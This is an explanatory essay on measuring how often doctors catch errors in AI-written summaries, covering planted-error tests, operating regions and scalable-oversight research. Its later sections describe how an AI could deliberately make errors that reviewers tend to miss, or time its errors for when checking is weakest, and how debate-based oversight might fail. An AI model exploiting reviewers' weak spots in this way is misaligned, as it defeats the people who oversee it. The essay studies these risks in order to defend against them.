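Many reviewers now use AI tools to find errors in AI output. In an early study from 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People working with the model wrote more complete reviews than people alone, and they reported fewer imaginary problems than the model alone. The models are long out of date, but the study showed that a test of AI help has to measure both the additional errors caught and the additional false alarms.

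More recent experiments show why both matter. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, about half of the 106 participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. For the Lojban questions, a suggestion might be to look up a particular word. The list made participants less willing to accept right answers but no more sceptical of wrong ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% without the list. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful, so better lists might have worked. Similarly, in Benk and Miller's experiment, AI recommendations changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity.

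AI help can also change the shape of the detection curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checking tool highlights 80% of errors at every level of difficulty. Doctors correct 99% of the highlighted errors. But they have come to rely on the tool, so they catch only 30% of the errors it doesn't highlight. Their total catch rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 30% = 85%

This is much better than the 55% that the doctors catch without help on 16-minute summaries, but worse than the 93% they usually catch on 4-minute summaries. The aided doctors have no 90% limit, because the tool's misses keep their catch rate below 90% at every summary length.

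A hospital that tests the tool only on hard summaries would therefore get too favourable a result. It should also include easy summaries and some errors that the tool misses. The doctors also need time to get used to the tool before the test, because they may check everything themselves on the first day but stop a month later.

### Time pressure

If a summary takes four minutes to check in full, a doctor with three minutes can check only about three-quarters of it. The catch rate then falls from 93% to about 70%, assuming the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the summary. Doctors who know where errors usually occur can do better by checking those parts first.

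Comparing fast and slow reviewers is a poor way to estimate the effect of haste, because a skilled person may be both fast and accurate. In the FAA benchmark, the slowest inspector took 1.8 times as long as the fastest over all ten tasks, yet time spent on the panels did not predict an inspector's 90% limit. The effect is clearer when people go faster than the task allows. In the second phase of the British study, the most common cause of missed cracks was that inspectors moved the probe faster than the procedure specified, so the signal on their screen was incomplete or missing.

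The hospital can compare how long doctors keep each summary open in the test and on the ward. If they take 5 minutes in the test and 2 on the ward, the hospital should repeat part of the test with a 2-minute limit. Allowing more time may achieve little. Recchia and colleagues let some participants research for longer than 20 minutes, but few chose to.

### Fatigue and boredom

Flight Safety Foundation's *Test Scores for Mechanical Ability and Concentration Appear to Be Valid Predictors* (1996) describes an experiment by the psychologist Richard Thackray. He asked 37 people with no inspection experience to check simulated rivets on a computer screen. They did two 60- to 90-minute sessions in one afternoon, checking 300 rivets in each.

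| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed rivets missed | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| False alarm rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Seconds per rivet | 12.4 | 10.9 |

Misses almost doubled, false alarms stayed the same, and participants worked faster. Thackray called the changes relatively small, and participants still felt fairly alert at the end. But a one-hour test would have measured a 5% miss rate for people who missed 10% later that afternoon.

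Professional inspectors may cope better. In the British study, they named boredom as one of their main problems, but their error rates did not vary with session length or interruptions. The study had only 11 inspectors and very few misses, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

The hospital should spread the test items over whole shifts, including the last hours of a night shift, and mix them with the doctors' other work. It should also randomize the order of the difficulty levels.

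### Knowing that someone is watching

People who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual. To allow for this, the British investigators made their test last six days, because earlier research suggested that people need two or three days to lose their self-consciousness and behave normally. The investigators also wanted enough time for boredom to set in.

A hospital can similarly run its test for several weeks and analyse the first days separately. If the catch rate starts at 95% and settles at 85%, the later figure better reflects daily work. But doctors will still recognise a test if the summaries arrive in a special folder or concern patients who are not on their ward.

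### Planting errors in live work

The most realistic test puts known errors into the reviewers' normal work. Records of daily work can't replace it, because they show which errors reviewers caught but not how many they missed. Heida and Grooteman, in *Airframe Inspection Reliability Using Field Inspection Data*, looked into using the Dutch air force's F-16 inspections as a source of reliability data. But the FAA researchers warn that a plot of the lengths of cracks found in service can look like a detection curve without being one. If inspectors check one part of an aircraft more often, the cracks they find there will be shorter, even if they are no better at finding short cracks.

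Airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. After the screener reports a threat or lets the bag pass, a message says that the image was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If a screener reports a threat and no message appears, the threat may be real and the normal alarm procedure follows. Over months, supervisors collect enough results to estimate how often screeners catch each type of threat.

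A hospital could run a similar programme in five steps:

1. Software picks a summary at random from the queue and holds back the original.
2. An expert plants an error in a copy and records the correct fact.
3. A doctor reviews the copy as part of the normal workload.
4. When the doctor approves or rejects it, the software records the result, withdraws the copy and reveals the planted error.
5. The doctor reviews the original, which may contain errors of its own, before anyone can use it.

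This measures the catch rate under the real workload, with real interruptions and an error rate close to the real one. To estimate false alarms, experts also have to check a sample of the errors doctors report in unaltered summaries, since some of them will be real.

The main difficulty is choosing how many errors to plant. Suppose the hospital reviews 500 summaries a week at the 4-minute level and the model makes an error in 1% of them. Planting errors in another 2% would give ten results a week, so the hospital would need 18 weeks to collect the 179 results for the fairer one-level test described earlier. Each of 30 doctors would see only about six planted errors in that time, but they would meet errors three times as often as before, which may make them more alert. Planting errors in only 0.2% of summaries would raise the error rate to just 1.2%, but collecting 179 results would take more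 than three years.

Revealing the planted errors also changes doctors' behaviour, because they learn how often they miss something and what to look for. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people stay willing to report rare targets afterwards. This is good for patients, but it means the programme measures doctors who receive regular feedback, so the hospital cannot assume the same catch rate if it stops planting errors. It could delay the feedback until the measurement ends, but then it would have to withdraw each altered copy without telling the doctor why, and doctors would soon notice that some summaries come back for a second review.

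Planting errors can also make it cheaper to reward vigilance, because the hospital knows which summaries contain them. In the earlier example, the hospital had to pay $111 for almost every summary when 1% were flawed. If it plants errors in 2% of summaries and pays only for catching those, the bonus must be at least $1/(0.02 × 0.9), or about $56 per catch. Doctors would earn that bonus on only 1.8% of summaries, so the average cost is $1 per summary. The hospital would have to deduct money for false alarms, because otherwise doctors could collect every bonus by reporting every summary as flawed.

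A planted error must never reach a patient. The hospital should keep altered copies in a system with no connection to the patient's record, and release a summary only if software confirms that it comes from the held-back original. If the software fails, it should release nothing. A doctor could still read a planted dose and repeat it to a nurse before finishing the review. The hospital should therefore plant errors only in duplicate summaries for patients who have already gone home, when nobody is waiting to act on what the doctor says, and send these duplicates to doctors as ordinary work. This takes extra review time, and doctors may recognise some of the duplicates.

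Staff should know that the programme exists and how the hospital will use the results, but not which summaries it has altered. If doctors fear punishment for every miss, they may report far too much or look for signs of tampering instead of checking the facts. The hospital can watch for this by comparing review times and the number of false alarms before and after the programme starts.

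## Setting the limits of reliance on human review

Once a hospital knows how often its doctors catch errors in daily work, it has to decide which AI summaries it can release based on their review. That decision requires an operating region, which is the range of tasks and working conditions in which a trial has shown that doctors catch a stated share of errors. The share they need to catch depends on how many errors the AI makes and how many the hospital can accept after review.

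### How many errors get through

Let e(x) be the share of summaries at difficulty x that contain an error, and d(x) the share of those errors that doctors catch. The share of summaries that still contain an error after review is

e(x) × (1 − d(x))

Suppose the AI makes an error in 5% of 4-minute summaries, 10% of 8-minute ones and 20% of 32-minute ones (these rates are invented). The lower bounds in the table are typical of the trial with 63 flawed summaries.

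| Minutes for a full expert check | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error before review | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 93% | 80% | 27% |
| **Summaries with an error after review** | **0.3%** | **2%** | **15%** |
| Errors caught, lower bound | 81% | 65% | 14% |
| **Summaries with an error after review, using the bound** | **1.0%** | **3.5%** | **17%** |

Using the bound nearly triples the rate at 4 minutes. It makes little difference at 32 minutes, where doctors miss most errors anyway.

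The AI's error rate is uncertain too. If experts check 43 random 4-minute summaries and find errors in two, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is 14%. Multiplying that by 19%, the miss rate at the lower bound on detection, gives about 2.7%, nearly eight times the original estimate. This is more cautious than 95% confidence requires, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

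The AI's error rate and the doctors' catch rate must be measured at the same difficulty. If the hospital has equal numbers of the three kinds of summary, the AI's average error rate is 11.7% and the doctors' average catch rate is 67%, so they miss 33% of errors on average. Multiplying 11.7% by 33% gives an estimate that 3.9% of summaries will contain an error after review. The true figure is 5.6%, because the AI makes most of its errors in the summaries where doctors are worst at catching them.

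Doctors can also add errors. If they needlessly change 5% of the correct 4-minute summaries and a tenth of those changes are wrong, they introduce errors into about 0.5% of all 4-minute summaries, which is more than the 0.3% in which they miss an error.

The number of errors doctors report is a poor substitute for this calculation. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions observe only the errors they catch. Of 1,000 summaries reviewed for 8 minutes each, 100 are flawed and doctors catch 80. If tired doctors catch only 60, reported errors fall by a quarter, and the hospital may conclude that the AI has improved.

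### Why 90% is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax

If the hospital can tolerate errors in a share r of reviewed summaries, doctors must catch at least 1 − r/e of them:

| AI error rate | Catch rate needed if 1 in 100 summaries may contain an error | Catch rate needed if 1 in 1,000 may |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 90% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 95% | 99.5% |

A 90% target is right only when the tolerable rate is a tenth of the AI's error rate. For 4-minute summaries and a tolerance of 1 in 100, it is too strict. The small trial's lower bound of 81% is enough here, although it couldn't support the hospital's 90% claim. If the errors could kill and the hospital tolerates only 1 in 1,000, a 90% target is too lax.

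The time spent on review matters as well. Review is worth its cost c if

c < e × d × H

where H is the cost of an error that gets through. *Counting the Bandages* gave its AI reviewers such prices: 27 minutes to check every figure in a draft and 10 hours for an escaped error, so full checking paid when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched near that point.

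Doctors at the hospital spend up to 15 minutes reviewing a 32-minute summary. Errors appear in 20% of summaries and doctors catch 27% of them, so review finds an error in 5.4% of summaries. Review is therefore worthwhile if a missed error would create more than about 4.6 hours of work. The hospital still can't treat an approved summary as correct, because doctors miss nearly three-quarters of errors.

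Bismut and Straub make the general case for setting thresholds by costs instead of convention. In their invented example, a repair costs 1 and a structural failure costs 800. Without an inspection, the cheapest choice is to leave the structure alone, at an expected cost of 0.94. An inspection with the best threshold lowers this to 0.65. If the threshold is chosen without regard to costs, the inspection lowers it only to 0.70, losing about a sixth of the benefit. An inspection has no value, however accurate it is, if its result would never change the decision.

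### Sending harder tasks to other checks

With a tolerance of 1 in 100, the hospital can use the limit to route tasks, relying on one doctor's review for summaries of up to 4 minutes and sending harder ones elsewhere. Software could compare every dose with the pharmacy's log, or specialists could check the summary without a time limit. The hospital could also split a 32-minute summary into eight parts of about 4 minutes each, although a doctor who sees only one part may miss a contradiction between two of them. Adding a second doctor helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. The hospital needs to measure how reliably each alternative catches errors, because otherwise it still won't know how many get through.

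AI systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Reviewers also need enough time to review everything they receive. Naito's condition is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose doctors have 33 hours a week, just enough to review 500 summaries at 4 minutes each. About two of those summaries will still contain an error after review. If the number of summaries doubles but the doctors' hours stay the same, they have 2 minutes for each summary and can check only half of it. Their catch rate falls to about 47%, and about 27 summaries a week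 will still contain an error after review.

The hospital would do better to review 500 properly and hold back the rest. Naito recommends limiting submissions where anyone can make them, as in patent examination, because the workload can grow exponentially. If it grows 30% a year, it will offset a doubling of the reviewers' capacity in only 2.6 years. A hospital's workload is easier to control because it depends on the number of patients.

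*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. If a competent reviewer couldn't finish in time, the action shouldn't wait in a queue for human approval. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often the machine is wrong, since a reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes errors isn't really reviewing its work.

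### Making the remaining errors survivable

The other use of the limit follows damage tolerance in aircraft design. The hospital assumes that summaries beyond the limit still contain errors and arranges its work so that those errors do little harm. For example, wards could take doses only from the prescription record, and doctors could check any fact in a long AI summary against the original record before an irreversible treatment.

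A similar idea appears in AI safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a company could make for using a slightly superhuman AI to do research. The company must show that the AI's error rate stays below some level ε, and that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that rate. In the paper's example, the AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

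This works only in a low-stakes setting. The largest loss one decision can cause, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can correct it, must be small compared with everything at stake.

The hospital can do the same calculation. Suppose an error in an appointment summary wastes at most two hours, and staff would notice a recurring problem within 100 summaries. The worst case is then 200 wasted hours. If 15% of the summaries are flawed, the expected loss is at most 30 hours. Both figures may be acceptable. But a single wrong dose can kill, so even frequent monitoring can't make drug doses a low-stakes use.

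### Operating regions with several variables

An operating region usually depends on more than difficulty. The table below gives the 90% limit for three invented doctors with different time limits. The average doctor follows the usual curve, and the log odds of a catch are 1 lower for the weaker doctor and 1 higher for the stronger one. A doctor who runs out of time checks only part of the summary and misses any error in the rest.

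| | 2 minutes allowed | 4 minutes allowed | 15 minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker doctor | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Average doctor | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Stronger doctor | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.0 |

With only 2 minutes, the doctor's skill makes little difference. Allowing more than 4 minutes doesn't raise the weaker doctor's limit, but it more than doubles the stronger doctor's.

A combination belongs in the region only if it also meets the false alarm limit. The lower threshold for suspicion ratings, for example, extended the 90% limit to 10.7 minutes but caused too many false alarms, so the larger region it produced doesn't count. In a real trial, the hospital should use confidence bounds for both requirements.

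The region must not extend past the combinations of conditions that the organisers tested, even if they tested each condition separately. Suppose they test all three doctors with 15 minutes but only the average doctor with 4 minutes, and find that the shorter time cuts the average doctor's limit by 18%, from 5.0 to 4.1 minutes. Applying the same cut to the stronger doctor gives a limit of 7.4 minutes, but the true limit is 4.3. At 7.4 minutes, this doctor would catch only half of the errors.

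In inspection, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data* (2021) likewise ties a demonstrated detection rate to "a specific set of examination parameters". A formula will give a detection rate for any combination of parameters, but outside the tested range that rate depends on the formula's assumptions.

### When is human checking worth having?

Two recent economic models give more formal answers, one about which cases to assign to people now and the other about how to preserve people's ability to check AI output.

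Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimate must be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true. They measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. Following the AI's estimate gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the AI should decide alone whenever this probability is higher than V(x).

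They call V(x) a sufficient statistic because it is all a designer needs to know about people's behaviour if people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys. This means that the wording must not matter, and that telling people 0.7 must have the same effect as telling them that the AI's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

The researchers first estimated V(x) from 1,501 people who each checked 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better by simply following it. The best policy was to let the AI decide alone unless its estimate lay between 0.33 and 0.69. A second experiment tested this policy and four others:

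| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Under the fifth policy, people saw a simplified three-level estimate and did about as well as they did with the full estimates. The AI alone would score 73.3%. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without AI estimates did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, which would violate the assumption.

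The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access. The share of cases that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people's contribution to accuracy falls from 2.3 points to 0.4.

A hospital that copied this method would need a goal other than accuracy, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For 4-minute summaries with a 5% error rate, where doctors catch 93% of the errors and wrongly flag 9% of the correct summaries, approving everything is right 95% of the time and the doctors are right 91% of the time. Maximizing accuracy would therefore mean abolishing the review, even though the review is worth having if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other goals, as long as the designer can measure how people's results on them vary with x.

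Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, ask what happens when an organisation relies on an automated checker that may fail. They measure evidence by the square of the sensitivity, d′, and assume that independent sources add up:

d′² = untrained ability + trained human skill + automated checker

With a false alarm rate of 5%, people detect Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors. Skill fades without practice, and new training takes time to work. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for so as to minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. A simulation gave these results:

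| Automated checker | Trained skill kept | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation lets more of that skill fade. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, but in the model, a better checker reduces the value of extra skill at every level of evidence when the false alarm rate is above about 2.3%.

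The organisation with the strong checker has the lowest expected costs of the three, because its checker catches nearly every error when it is working. A rule that people must always be able to catch half of the errors on their own would raise that organisation's costs by about 15% and wouldn't change the other two's. When the checker fails, people can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the strong-checker organisation's detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

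An organisation also needs a reserve of reviewer skill to cover the time before new training takes effect. If 10% of trained skill fades each period and new training first helps after four periods, reviewers must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the skill they need. To meet a 90% detection requirement, they must start at about 96%.

The evidence that skill fades in this way is still limited. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Differences in patients or effort could explain part of the drop.

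Each model omits what the other covers. Agarwal and colleagues treat V(x) as a fixed property of the reviewers, but if a better AI cuts the reviewers' share of cases from 45.5% to 13.9%, they get less practice and V(x) may fall. The hospital can use Agarwal and colleagues' method to choose which summaries its doctors review, then the other method to decide how much extra practice the doctors need.

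### Errors that avoid the reviewers' strengths

A detection curve shows average detection rates for a sample of errors, and an AI's future errors may not resemble that sample. Suppose ten types of error are equally common in 4-minute summaries, and doctors catch 99% of the errors of nine types but only 39% of the tenth, for an average of 93%. If the AI then makes only errors of the tenth type, 61% of its errors get through, and the share of summaries that are flawed after review rises from 0.3% to 3%, even though the doctors are as good at catching each type as before.

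An AI could deliberately look for its reviewers' weak spots, but even without such intent, training on human approval can favour errors that people overlook, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. They also warn that people and AI agents may combine many pieces of research that share the same hidden flaw and treat them as independent support. Later work would eventually expose such errors in most fields, but in AI safety, developers might already have released a dangerous system by then.

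An AI that acts strategically could also time its errors for when review is weakest. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors on average over time, but 78.5% when the checker first fails. Repeated attempts would also help the AI, because even if each of ten errors independently has a 93% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all ten is only about 48%.

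Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to design oversight that can withstand unknown human errors, which they attribute to causes such as limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Their post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts from debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a person judges. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

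One debater, Alice, argues that the answer is right, and the other, Bob, argues that it is wrong. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and overwrite the human's responses to them. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after these changes. A conclusion that depends on a single human judgement therefore fails, but one that people could reach by many different routes may succeed.

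A reader of the post raised the serious objection that the questions relevant to any one case may be such a small share of all questions that Bob could overwrite every relevant one. Alice could then win only with a proof that didn't need human judgement.

A measured curve can help estimate ε. For 4-minute summaries, doctors miss an error in 0.3% of cases. If they also report 5% of sound summaries as flawed, they are wrong on about 5% of all summaries. The hospital can add a confidence bound and repeat the calculation for any mix of difficulties it has tested.

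But the curve doesn't show which questions make up that 5%, and the figure holds only for the tested mix. The post distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would ask them. If the debaters asked only questions from that 5%, people would be wrong every time, even though ε was correct for the normal mix. Developers can see which questions their trained systems ask, so they could test people on those. They would have to test again after further training, since the questions may change.

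Many important questions also have no known answer to score people against. According to the post's discussion, larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, which would give at least some information about ε. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but according to the same discussion, this would set ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe.

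Other theoretical work could use measurements more directly. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and each user must supply both rates. If these are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. A trial like the hospital's could estimate how often people carry out the check incorrectly.

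*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a debate method with worst-case guarantees, while an earlier method had only average-case guarantees. Both methods cover the same problems, those with sufficiently stable answers. The new method still relies on human judgements to settle the debate. Buhl and colleagues list sufficiently reliable human input as a separate assumption of their safety argument.

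The practical reply to the worst-case objection is to have a separate team, with AI help, search for errors that reviewers miss. The organisers then confirm the results with new reviewers and base the operating region on the catch rate for the worst error type, 39% in the example above, instead of the 93% average. This gives a more cautious region, but a more capable AI may find weaknesses that the search team didn't. So a low catch rate on ordinary errors is good evidence against relying on review, but a high catch rate supports relying on it only if the AI isn't choosing which errors to make. If it might be, the hospital needs protections that work even when reviewers miss an error.

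### When to test again

An operating region is no longer valid when the conditions it was based on change. The clearest case is a new AI model, even one that makes fewer errors. Suppose the error rate at 4 minutes falls from 5% to 2%, but the remaining errors are subtler and doctors catch only 70% of them. The share of flawed summaries after review then rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Time matters too, because skills fade. Gan and Gan describe how US nuclear regulators deal with this. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year.

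The hospital could adopt the following rule, whose numbers build on the earlier sample sizes:

| Event | What the hospital does before relying on the region again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Experts check a new random sample of summaries, then doctors do a full trial with at least 126 flawed and 250 sound ones |
| New checking tool, instructions or time limit | A full trial under the new conditions, plus a test without the tool if doctors must be able to work when it fails |
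| New group of reviewers | A full trial with at least ten of them |
| New type of error | Doctors must catch 29 out of 29 errors of that type at the claimed difficulty, or the hospital excludes it from its claim |
| Every quarter | Doctors review 60 new planted errors at 4 minutes, and nine or more misses suspend the region |
| Every year | A full trial, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The hospital can collect the quarterly results by planting errors in live work. If doctors still catch 93% of errors, they have only a 2% chance of nine or more misses in any quarter. If their catch rate has fallen to 80%, the chance is 87%. The rule is much less sensitive to smaller declines. At a catch rate of 85%, the chance is only 56%, so the hospital should also look at several quarters together. It should track false alarms as well.

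After a suspension, the hospital looks for the cause, sends 4-minute summaries to its other checks and runs a full trial with new items. In the meantime, it can't assume that its doctors will do better on easier summaries, because if they have started to skim, they may miss errors in 1-minute summaries too.
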